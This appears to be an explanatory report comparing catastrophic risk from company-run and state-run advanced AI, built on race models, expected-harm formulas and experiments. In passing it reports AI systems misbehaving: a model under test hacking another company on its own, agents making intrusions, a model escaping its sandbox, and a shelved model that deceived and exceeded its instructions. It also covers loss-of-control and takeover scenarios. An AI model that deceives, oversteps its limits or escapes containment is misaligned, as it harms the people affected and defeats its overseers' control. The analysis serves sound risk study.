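# Comparative risk of profit-driven and state-controlled advanced AI

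## What is being compared

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, up to systems that exceed people at most work. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build nearly all of these systems. Governments buy them, regulate them to varying degrees, and increasingly want a say in how they develop. People in AI governance have long disagreed about whether advanced AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when companies control it for profit or when governments control it for security and power.

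Public debate usually treats the question as a choice between company and government control of AI. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, head of rival OpenAI, Amodei replied "No one. Honestly, no one," as Fortune (2025) reported. Altman has since written that he is "terrified" of AI companies acting as though they had more power than the government, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds to such proposals by arguing that every big technological revolution brings calls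 for central political control, always on the same grounds.

"Company or government" is a poor way to put the choice because a democracy with working courts and a one-party state are both governments. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* makes this point in its headline. Many people also tell pollsters that they want neither companies nor government to police AI alone. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let Americans pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside both government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency (33%) and AI companies (21%). These answers concern who should regulate AI, which is a separate question from who should run it.

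### Four senses of control

Much of the confusion comes from the word "control". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They treat control as always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one party can control a situation in which another has lost control. For example, a company may fully control its model while the public has no say, and a general may decide where to use a model without knowing how the company trained it.

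It helps to separate who owns an AI system, who directs its development, who uses it, and what aim it is given.

Ownership and direction are the easiest to separate, because a state can own shares in a company without directing it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would take 50% of the stock in companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) write in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that the plan's voting shares and board seats would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens. An article in Tech Policy Press argues instead that a state stake is safe only if it is "structurally passive", so that the public shares in the profits and officials stay out of what the models are allowed to express. Both are forms of public ownership, but only the senator's plan would give the government power over company decisions.

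Control of AI development can also shift without a change in ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government merges work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks) into one project under its direct control. According to the paper, this would not require literal nationalisation, though the practical result could be similar.

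Use concerns who operates the finished system and for what tasks. The aim is harder to define because it covers both the purpose someone wants the system to serve and the objectives that training and instructions build into it. Engineers call a system "aligned" when it acts in line with human intentions, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A model can therefore be perfectly aligned with its controller and still be dangerous to everyone else.

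Four cases, placed on this grid, look like this:

| Case | Who owns it | Who directs development | Who uses it | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private US laboratory | Founders and investors | Company executives | Customers | Revenue, beside a stated public mission |
| Chinese company | Shareholders | Executives answerable to the party-state | Customers, and anyone who downloads an open model | Revenue, within political limits |
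| Company's model in an army | Founders and investors | Mostly the company | The army | Military advantage, within contract terms |
| Government-run project | The state, or companies under its orders | Officials | Public agencies | National security, or public service |

The founders of the private laboratories did not describe them as profit-driven, although they look like the clearest case of control for profit. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that OpenAI and then Anthropic began among developers who feared the effects of unrestrained corporate AI, and argue that market incentives later co-opted both. If they are right, a laboratory's aim, shown in the last column, can change while every other column stays the same.

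Chinese companies are harder to classify as profit-driven or state-controlled. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has private shareholders and sells to customers like other technology firms. It also answers to a party-state that sets political limits on what AI services may produce. CBS News mentions research suggesting that Qwen may give government-friendly answers to controversial questions by design. That evidence is thin, and it concerns what Qwen says, not whether officials decide which systems Alibaba trains or how much risk it takes.

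When an army buys a company's model, the dispute is over how it is used. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* sums up the US military's position as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it". Anthropic wanted to keep a veto over two uses, fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI pursued a contract instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was willing to write the company's "red lines" into it, including a bar on powering autonomous weapons. Under such a contract, a company still has some control over use, but only to the extent that it can detect violations and enforce the terms once the model is inside a military network.

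Government-run AI projects are so far mainly proposals, and the proposals differ considerably. The centralised AGI project is a national-security undertaking. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), the "AI Public Option" that Schneier and Sanders prefer to the senator's fund would have public institutions develop and operate models under democratic control. A state government could run one without military involvement. A project's motive matters as much as its legal form. President Trump refused to slow AI development because "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. A public project built on that reasoning would face different pressures from one built to answer citizens' questions about benefits.

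The categories are also converging. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, opposes nationalisation because he thinks it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how corporate governance starts to closely resemble state governance once a laboratory classifies its own models as high-risk and ties their release to monitoring and trusted access.

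Some cases are mixed, so this report classifies AI by its *controller*, the organisation that decides how a system is built, released and used. *Profit-driven AI* is AI whose controller is a company answerable mainly to investors and customers. *State-controlled AI* is AI whose development or use a government directs, whoever owns it. The same model can therefore count as profit-driven when a bank rents it and as state-controlled when an army gives it targets.

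### Catastrophe, severity, oversight and loss of control

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths, the collapse of major institutions or the permanent loss of human control. This is a far higher bar than the one in law. California's 2025 statute on large AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the line at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also take one of three routes:

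- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The low threshold suits a statute meant to prompt early reports and safety plans. But the definition cannot be used to compare companies with governments, because it expressly excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and so would not count a war that began with a lawful order, however many people it killed.

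*Severity* is how bad a harm is once it happens, measured by deaths, lost output, duration and whether recovery is possible. The last two can matter more than the size of the initial loss. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs amplified one another's moves until a trillion dollars of stock value had vanished within minutes, but the market soon recovered. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) compares this with a "flash war", in which automated defence systems attack and counter-attack too fast for people to step in, and where nobody could count on a quick recovery.

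*Oversight* is the power of outsiders, such as courts, regulators, legislatures, auditors and the press, to see what a controller is doing and to stop it. Both abilities are needed, because a newspaper that discovers a reckless project may be unable to halt it, and a court with the power to halt the project may never hear about it. AI researchers often use the same word for a developer's monitoring of its own model, but that monitoring is part of how careful the controller is.

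*Loss of control* means an AI system pursuing aims its controller did not choose and can no longer correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar but stricter definition, under which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scale from the evaluation group Apollo Research that grades loss of control in three bands: "deviation" for harm too small to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control for severe damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for maximal and permanent damage.

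A recent incident shows why the degrees are useful. In 2026 an OpenAI model under internal test hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own, as CBS News reported. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen that aim. The incident seems to belong in the lowest band, because OpenAI was able to investigate the breach afterwards and publish a report on it. It was not an isolated case, since Hendrix lists intrusions by AI agents from Anthropic and Meta in the same period. An *AI agent* is a system that takes actions over many steps instead of only answering questions.

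Loss of control in this sense is different from a controller using an obedient system to do terrible things. If a ruler uses AI to crush an opposition, Chin and colleagues would count this as a loss of control for the citizens, who no longer control their country, but the ruler still controls the AI. Treating the two cases as the same would hide much of the disagreement about whether to fear AI systems themselves or the people who own them.

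### Expected harm

With these terms the comparison takes the form of a simple sum. For each controller, and for each kind of harm, multiply three factors, then add up the results:

expected harm = Σ (chance that the controller causes the harm × chance that oversight fails to stop it × severity of the harm)

The sign Σ means a sum over every kind of harm, such as a financial crash, a war, a seizure of power, an engineered pandemic or a loss of control.

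The chance of causing a harm covers accidents and deliberate acts. It should also cover provocation, because a controller can raise the chance of war without attacking anyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes judging any project to build advanced AI by whether it is legitimate, safe, peaceful and not prone to misuse. "Peaceful" here means, among other things, that the project does not alarm another state into starting a conflict.

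The chance that oversight fails is the probability that no outsider stops the harm in time, given that the controller has set it going. Because the two factors multiply, a reckless company under effective regulators may be either safer or more dangerous than a careful ministry that nobody can inspect. Good oversight lowers the first factor as well as the second, because a controller that expects inspectors to catch it will probably attempt less.

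The severity of a harm depends mainly on what kind of harm it is, since a war kills as many people no matter whose system started it. Where the controller does change the size of the harm, it is cleaner to treat the smaller and larger versions as separate kinds of harm.

A controller that is worse on most kinds of harm is not necessarily worse overall, because one very severe harm can outweigh all the others combined, even if it is unlikely. When harms are added up, the harm from a war caused by a crash should be counted only once. The two totals must also cover the same number of years and equally capable systems, or the comparison could be between current chatbots and future superhuman weapons planners. Deaths and lost output need a common measure, and reasonable people disagree about what it should be.

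The sum also leaves out legitimacy, one of the four tests listed above, so an arrangement could score well on expected harm even though nobody consented to it.

### The usual pairing

People who compare the two forms of control often associate profit-driven AI with financial disruption and state-controlled AI with military *escalation*, a move to a more violent or threatening stage of a conflict. This pairing is intuitive because companies trade in markets and states command armies. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly divide the *AI race*, competition in which each developer gains by moving sooner and so has reason to spend less on safety. They argue that military competition pushes states towards autonomous weapons and automatic retaliation, while corporate competition pushes firms to release products before they are safe and to replace workers until the economy depends on AI.

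Pairing companies with financial crashes and states with war is an assumption. Testing it would require separate estimates of each harm under each controller, and then a comparison of a crash with a war. Hendrycks and colleagues do not quite support the pairing. They discuss the Flash Crash in the context of war, as a model for how automated armies might fail, and their corporate disasters are exploding cars, crashed airliners and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, not bank runs. Each controller could also contribute to the other harm. A state's cyberattack could close another country's banks, and an army's targeting software may be a commercial product that a company rushed to market. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that governments and corporations could each use AI to entrench their own power, a harm the pairing leaves out.

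## Why companies seeking profit take risks with advanced AI

A company that releases a dangerous product keeps the profit but may bear only part of the damage. Economists call the damage that falls on others an *externality*. With most products, a court can make the company pay for that damage, which gives it a reason to be careful. This incentive is weaker for advanced AI, because the worst harms could cost more than everything the company owns.

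### What a company stands to lose

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a system that has some chance p of causing a disaster. If the release goes well, the company gains V and everyone else gains B. If it goes badly, the world suffers a total harm H, but the company can lose at most its own assets A, because its shareholders do not owe the remainder if it goes bankrupt.

The release looks worthwhile to the company when its expected gain exceeds its expected loss:

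(1 − p) × V > p × A, so p < V / (V + A)

Society makes the same comparison, but counts all the gains and all the harm:

(1 − p) × (V + B) > p × H, so p < (V + B) / (V + B + H)

Suppose that, for a hypothetical company, V and A are $1 trillion each, B is $4 trillion and H is $100 trillion. The company should then accept any chance of disaster up to 50%, while society should accept at most 5/105, or a little under 5%. Any risk between those two limits is worth taking for the company but not for society.

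The company's formula does not include H, so if the disaster were ten times worse, society's limit would fall to about 0.5% while the company's would stay at 50%. A harm of $100 trillion is also far from the worst case. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at roughly $10 million, as US policymakers do. At that value, $100 trillion corresponds to about ten million deaths, and the deaths of all eight billion people alive would lower society's limit to about one in 16,000.

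The company's own assets affect its choice more. If it had only $200 billion left to lose, the highest risk it would accept would rise from 50% to 83%, so a company in financial trouble has reason to take bigger risks.

Executives and shareholders would die in the worst disasters too, which should make them more careful than the profit motive alone suggests. But they would still be weighing their own lives against their own gains. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that some operators may decide, by their own calculation, that the risk is worth taking.

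The company can also be too cautious, because it ignores B as well as H. If a court could somehow make the company pay for the whole $100 trillion in harm while it kept only its own $1 trillion gain, the company would refuse any risk above about 1%, and society would lose some releases worth having.

### What rivals add

If a rival is going to release an equally dangerous system anyway, a company cannot avoid the disaster by holding back its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, makes this point formally. In its model, the catastrophe is part of every player's payoff, so it cancels out when each player decides when to deploy, and increasing its size does not deter anyone.

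Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that split limited resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

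These arguments explain why a company joins a race. How much safety it then gives up is the subject of an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- Each team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
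- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures rivalry: at e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety because skill mostly decides the race, but when µ is small, it can go much faster by accepting a little danger.

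Consider two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Both choose the same s, so each wins half the time. Now one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change course once gain and cost are equal:

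se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(2e)

Both teams choose total safety when µ is at least 2e. With µ = 1 and full rivalry (e = 1), both choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If rivalry falls by half, to e = 1/2, the chance of disaster falls to zero because µ then equals 2e.

What the teams know changes these results. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a close race is a dangerous one. Putting µ = 1 into the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives these chances of disaster:

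| Teams and rivalry | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more rivalry never lowers the risk of disaster, and the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With the importance of skill at µ = 5 and rivalry at e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

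The formulas don't refer to profit, so all of these results hold for states as well as firms. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust "between nations and groups", and the EA Forum's *AI race* notes that the model fits any technology whose first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits. The size of e probably differs, however. A company that loses the race may still make money by renting the winner's model, while a state may fear for its survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such fear could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

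The model also has no limited liability. Every team bears the full loss from a disaster, and the teams still cut corners. A race between companies therefore adds to the problem of capped losses, and solving one problem would leave the other in place.

### How much of the danger comes from racing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much racing adds to the risk. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power between customers, research and safety during a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

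The laboratories hurry because they compete for the commercial prize and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. How much each cause contributes to the gap in catastrophe risk depends on which one the calculation removes first. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65% of the gap if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that risk is 25%.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose to devote half their computing power to research. The contest's share is therefore partly whatever speed the other forces don't explain. The direction of the effect is less open to these doubts, since the contest pushes towards speed in every version where the model can be fitted.

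The common rule in this model would not satisfy society as described in the first calculation, because it serves the laboratories' joint interests and leaves out losses to everyone else. Even if companies stopped racing and acted as one, there would still be a limit on what they could lose but no limit on the harm they could cause.

It is less clear whether one company can slow the others by slowing down first. UChicago Harris reports that in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. In both models, having more firms shifts effort towards speed.

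OpenAI's safety policy includes a version of this logic. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would not do so lightly and would keep its own safeguards more protective. The clause still makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on its least careful rival, much as in the race model.

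### How people behave in a race

Models assume that people respond to incentives, and experiments can test this assumption. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on pairs of online participants who each played a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front when the race ended won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

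Players who chose Unsafe risked their own earnings. A winner who had always played Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. Playing Unsafe half the time halved that chance. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the researchers analysed data from 338.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The 10% group differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added the 10% group later. Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict who played Unsafe.

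The payoffs may explain why the higher risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round game, the average length under the rules, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 units, even at the 90% setting. If both play Unsafe in every round at that setting, each can expect about 7 units.

The evidence that falling behind drives Unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from analyses the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. In their fullest regression, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played Safe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player's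 own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect of a larger lead was to raise the odds of another.

There is better evidence that participants copied their rivals. The odds that a participant played Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice, depending on the regression. In a different model that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result was just short of statistical significance. The experiment also left out the externality, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

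Earlier role-playing games had bleaker results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, in which teams represented the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players acting as companies urged governments to take safety seriously, then cut corners on it near the end of the game.

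Most of these games included people who worked in AI or were training to, so ignorance of the risks does not explain the result. But the three facilitators had designed the game, relied largely on memory and had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting could mean losing, and players faced no real consequences. Real companies have since done what no team in those games did, at a time when delay was expensive.

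### Commercial pressure in late 2026

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Fortune reported in December that its annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. A company in that position depends on investors, who need to believe that the next model will sell.

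The companies that supply the computing power have committed themselves even further. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The companies must pay much of this money even if demand is weak, so a slow year is costly.

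Safety work also uses computing power that could serve paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI in September stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because demand had outgrown capacity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that, in the same period, containing increasingly autonomous models was starting to require substantial computing resources and slower training.

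### What makes companies careful

Liability is the most direct check on this risk-taking, provided that courts and regulators enforce it. A product might either earn a company $1 billion or cause a disaster with $10 billion of damage, which the company could afford to pay. To maximize expected profit, the company should refuse any chance of disaster above 1/11, or about 9%. Liability can therefore make a profit-seeking company quite cautious about harms of this size. The deterrent effect stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's assets, and it shrinks if the company expects to escape some judgments. In the trillion-dollar example, a company that expected to pay in only half of all disasters would accept a risk of up to 67% instead of 50%.

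Insurance can make companies slightly more careful, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. But insurers cap their payouts and have limited capital, so they have little reason to factor into premiums the part of a catastrophe's damage that nobody could claim for.

Customers and reputation affect a company's future sales, and this pressure can lead it to withhold a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

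OpenAI showed real restraint by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra in the middle of a race. It had been releasing models "at breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra and two further models in September alone (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But a purely commercial company might have made the same decision, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, as a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that month.

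OpenAI's pause in August is stronger evidence that a company will limit risks its customers never see. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. No customer was using that model. eWeek adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. But the pause followed a failure, and a company cannot learn this way if its first accident is a catastrophe.

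Employees may be the broadest check on a company's risk-taking. They see dangers before outsiders do, they are hard to replace, and they can care about harms that would never cost the company money. Siddiqui links OpenAI's turn toward greater caution in September to resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and to security disclosures. But employees do not always succeed. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees told a court that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, and the restructuring later went ahead.

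The terms of that restructuring are meant to remove profit from some decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's commercial arm must consider only its mission when it makes decisions about safety and security, and the nonprofit that oversees it can stop it from releasing a model. In the first calculation, this means the company should ignore V and count H. Nearly a year later, the group found only limited evidence that the nonprofit was trying to do its job.

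Liability and insurance therefore mostly do not cover harms that far exceed a company's value, and customers' choices are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened. That leaves the judgement of staff, executives and directors, who may care about these harms but face a disadvantage when they act alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. In late November it called for limits that would bind every laboratory, but it did not say where the first limit should lie or what a company would have to show to pass it.

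## Why governments seeking security take risks with advanced AI

Governments may accept a large risk of disaster from advanced AI if they believe that a rival state would otherwise gain the power to dominate them. They may do this even though they have more reason than companies to be careful. A company can lose no more than it owns, but a government that causes a catastrophe may lose its own citizens, and even the state itself.

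Political scientists call the underlying problem the *security dilemma*. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel threatened and respond in kind. A country that buys missiles for its own defence cannot prove that it will never fire them first, so its neighbour buys missiles too, and both spend money without becoming safer.

AI may worsen the dilemma because its capabilities are hard to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that officials can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may think it would win a war. A lead could also grow suddenly if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

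The greatest fear is that superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly every task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the gain in military power would have to be abrupt, since rivals could match a gradual one, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate. Experts disagree about whether any AI could do this, but a government may act on the fear alone. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead.

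### When racing looks worthwhile

Suppose a state must choose between racing to build such a system and waiting. If it races, there is a chance p of a disaster that costs it H. If it waits, there is a chance q that a rival gets there first and imposes a feared loss L, such as subjugation. Racing looks better when its expected loss is smaller:

pH < qL, so p < q × L/H

If q is 0.5 and L is 0.4 times H, the state accepts up to a 20% chance of disaster. This limit depends on H, unlike the company's limit in the previous section. If the disaster were twice as bad and L stayed the same, the state's limit would halve to 10%, while the company's would not change.

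The rival's system could also cause a disaster, and the damage would cross borders. If the rival gets there first and its system fails with chance r, the expected loss from waiting becomes:

q × [rH + (1 − r)L]

If r is 20%, the highest risk the state will accept rises from 20% to 26%. If the rival is as accident-prone as the state (r = p), that limit is about 29%. If the rival is also certain to succeed (q = 1), H no longer affects the decision, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and the state races at any risk short of certain disaster.

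The rule favors racing too much in one respect, because it assumes that a state that races will win. If racing only cuts the rival's chance of winning from 50% to 25%, and the rival's system is safe, the limit falls from 20% to about 13%.

Officials can also misjudge L. If they believe it is 0.4 of H when it is really 0.1, they will accept a risk of up to 20% when they should stop at 5%. At a 15% risk, they would be taking on an expected loss of 0.15H to avoid one of 0.05H. Errors in q and L multiply, so if the true q were 0.25, the right limit would be 2.5%.

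Officials in Washington may be making such mistakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies meant to beat China. This evidence bears more on q than on L, and what China does in secret is harder to judge. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lead them to underestimate both the danger of building it and the danger of losing the race.

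Some governments might consider defeat as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If American officials consider Chinese dominance as great a loss as human extinction, they race, because 10% is the smaller risk. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

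### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman criticise this kind of plan by granting the assumptions its supporters need and examining what else follows from them. These assumptions are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first.

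One consequence is a danger of war. If the advantage is decisive, a well-informed rival will see the project as a threat to its survival and will have reason to attack before it is finished. The rival may hope that a limited strike, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, will not lead to full-scale war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, none of them promising:

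- China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its project. But data centres, energy use and chip supplies are hard to conceal.
- China might hold back because it expects to win. But then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying does not solve the problem, because China keeps pace if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

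The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous and more likely. A system that can defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat the state that built it. It would probably have to improve very fast to outpace every rival, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. A decisive advantage therefore raises p and H along with L in the rule above.

Even a system that stays under control would concentrate power at home. The company, project leader or security agency that ran it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use that advantage to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

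Counting these harms makes racing less attractive. A 10% chance of a war half as bad as H, for example, lowers the acceptable risk of an accident from 20% to 15%. But Katzke and Futerman's main objection is that the rule treats q as fixed. China may be racing only because the United States is, in which case American restraint would lower q.

They call this situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival's choice. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a 1/9 chance (about 11%) of doing the same. This threshold is low because they chose 10 as the payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 3, the state would need to be more than 50% confident.

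Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out more carefully when trust can make a difference. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state slower, though it may still win. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. Measuring both losses against a safe win, their formulas give these results:

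| Size of L compared with H | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Above about 39% | Races, whatever the other does |
| Between about 10% and 39% | Does what it expects the other to do |
| Below about 10% | Pauses, whatever the other does |

At the 40% used earlier, both states only just choose to race. Doubling the uncertainty makes a sprint less likely to decide who wins and moves the two boundaries to about 57% and 32%. Because 40% falls between them, trust would then be enough to stop the race.

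A clear lead can also make the two states' best choices differ. If uncertainty is again low, L is 40% of H, and the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader does best to pause and the weaker state does best to race. The 15% risk is a rough figure based on expert surveys, and the model allows each state only one decision, so its boundaries are best read as showing the direction of each factor's effect.

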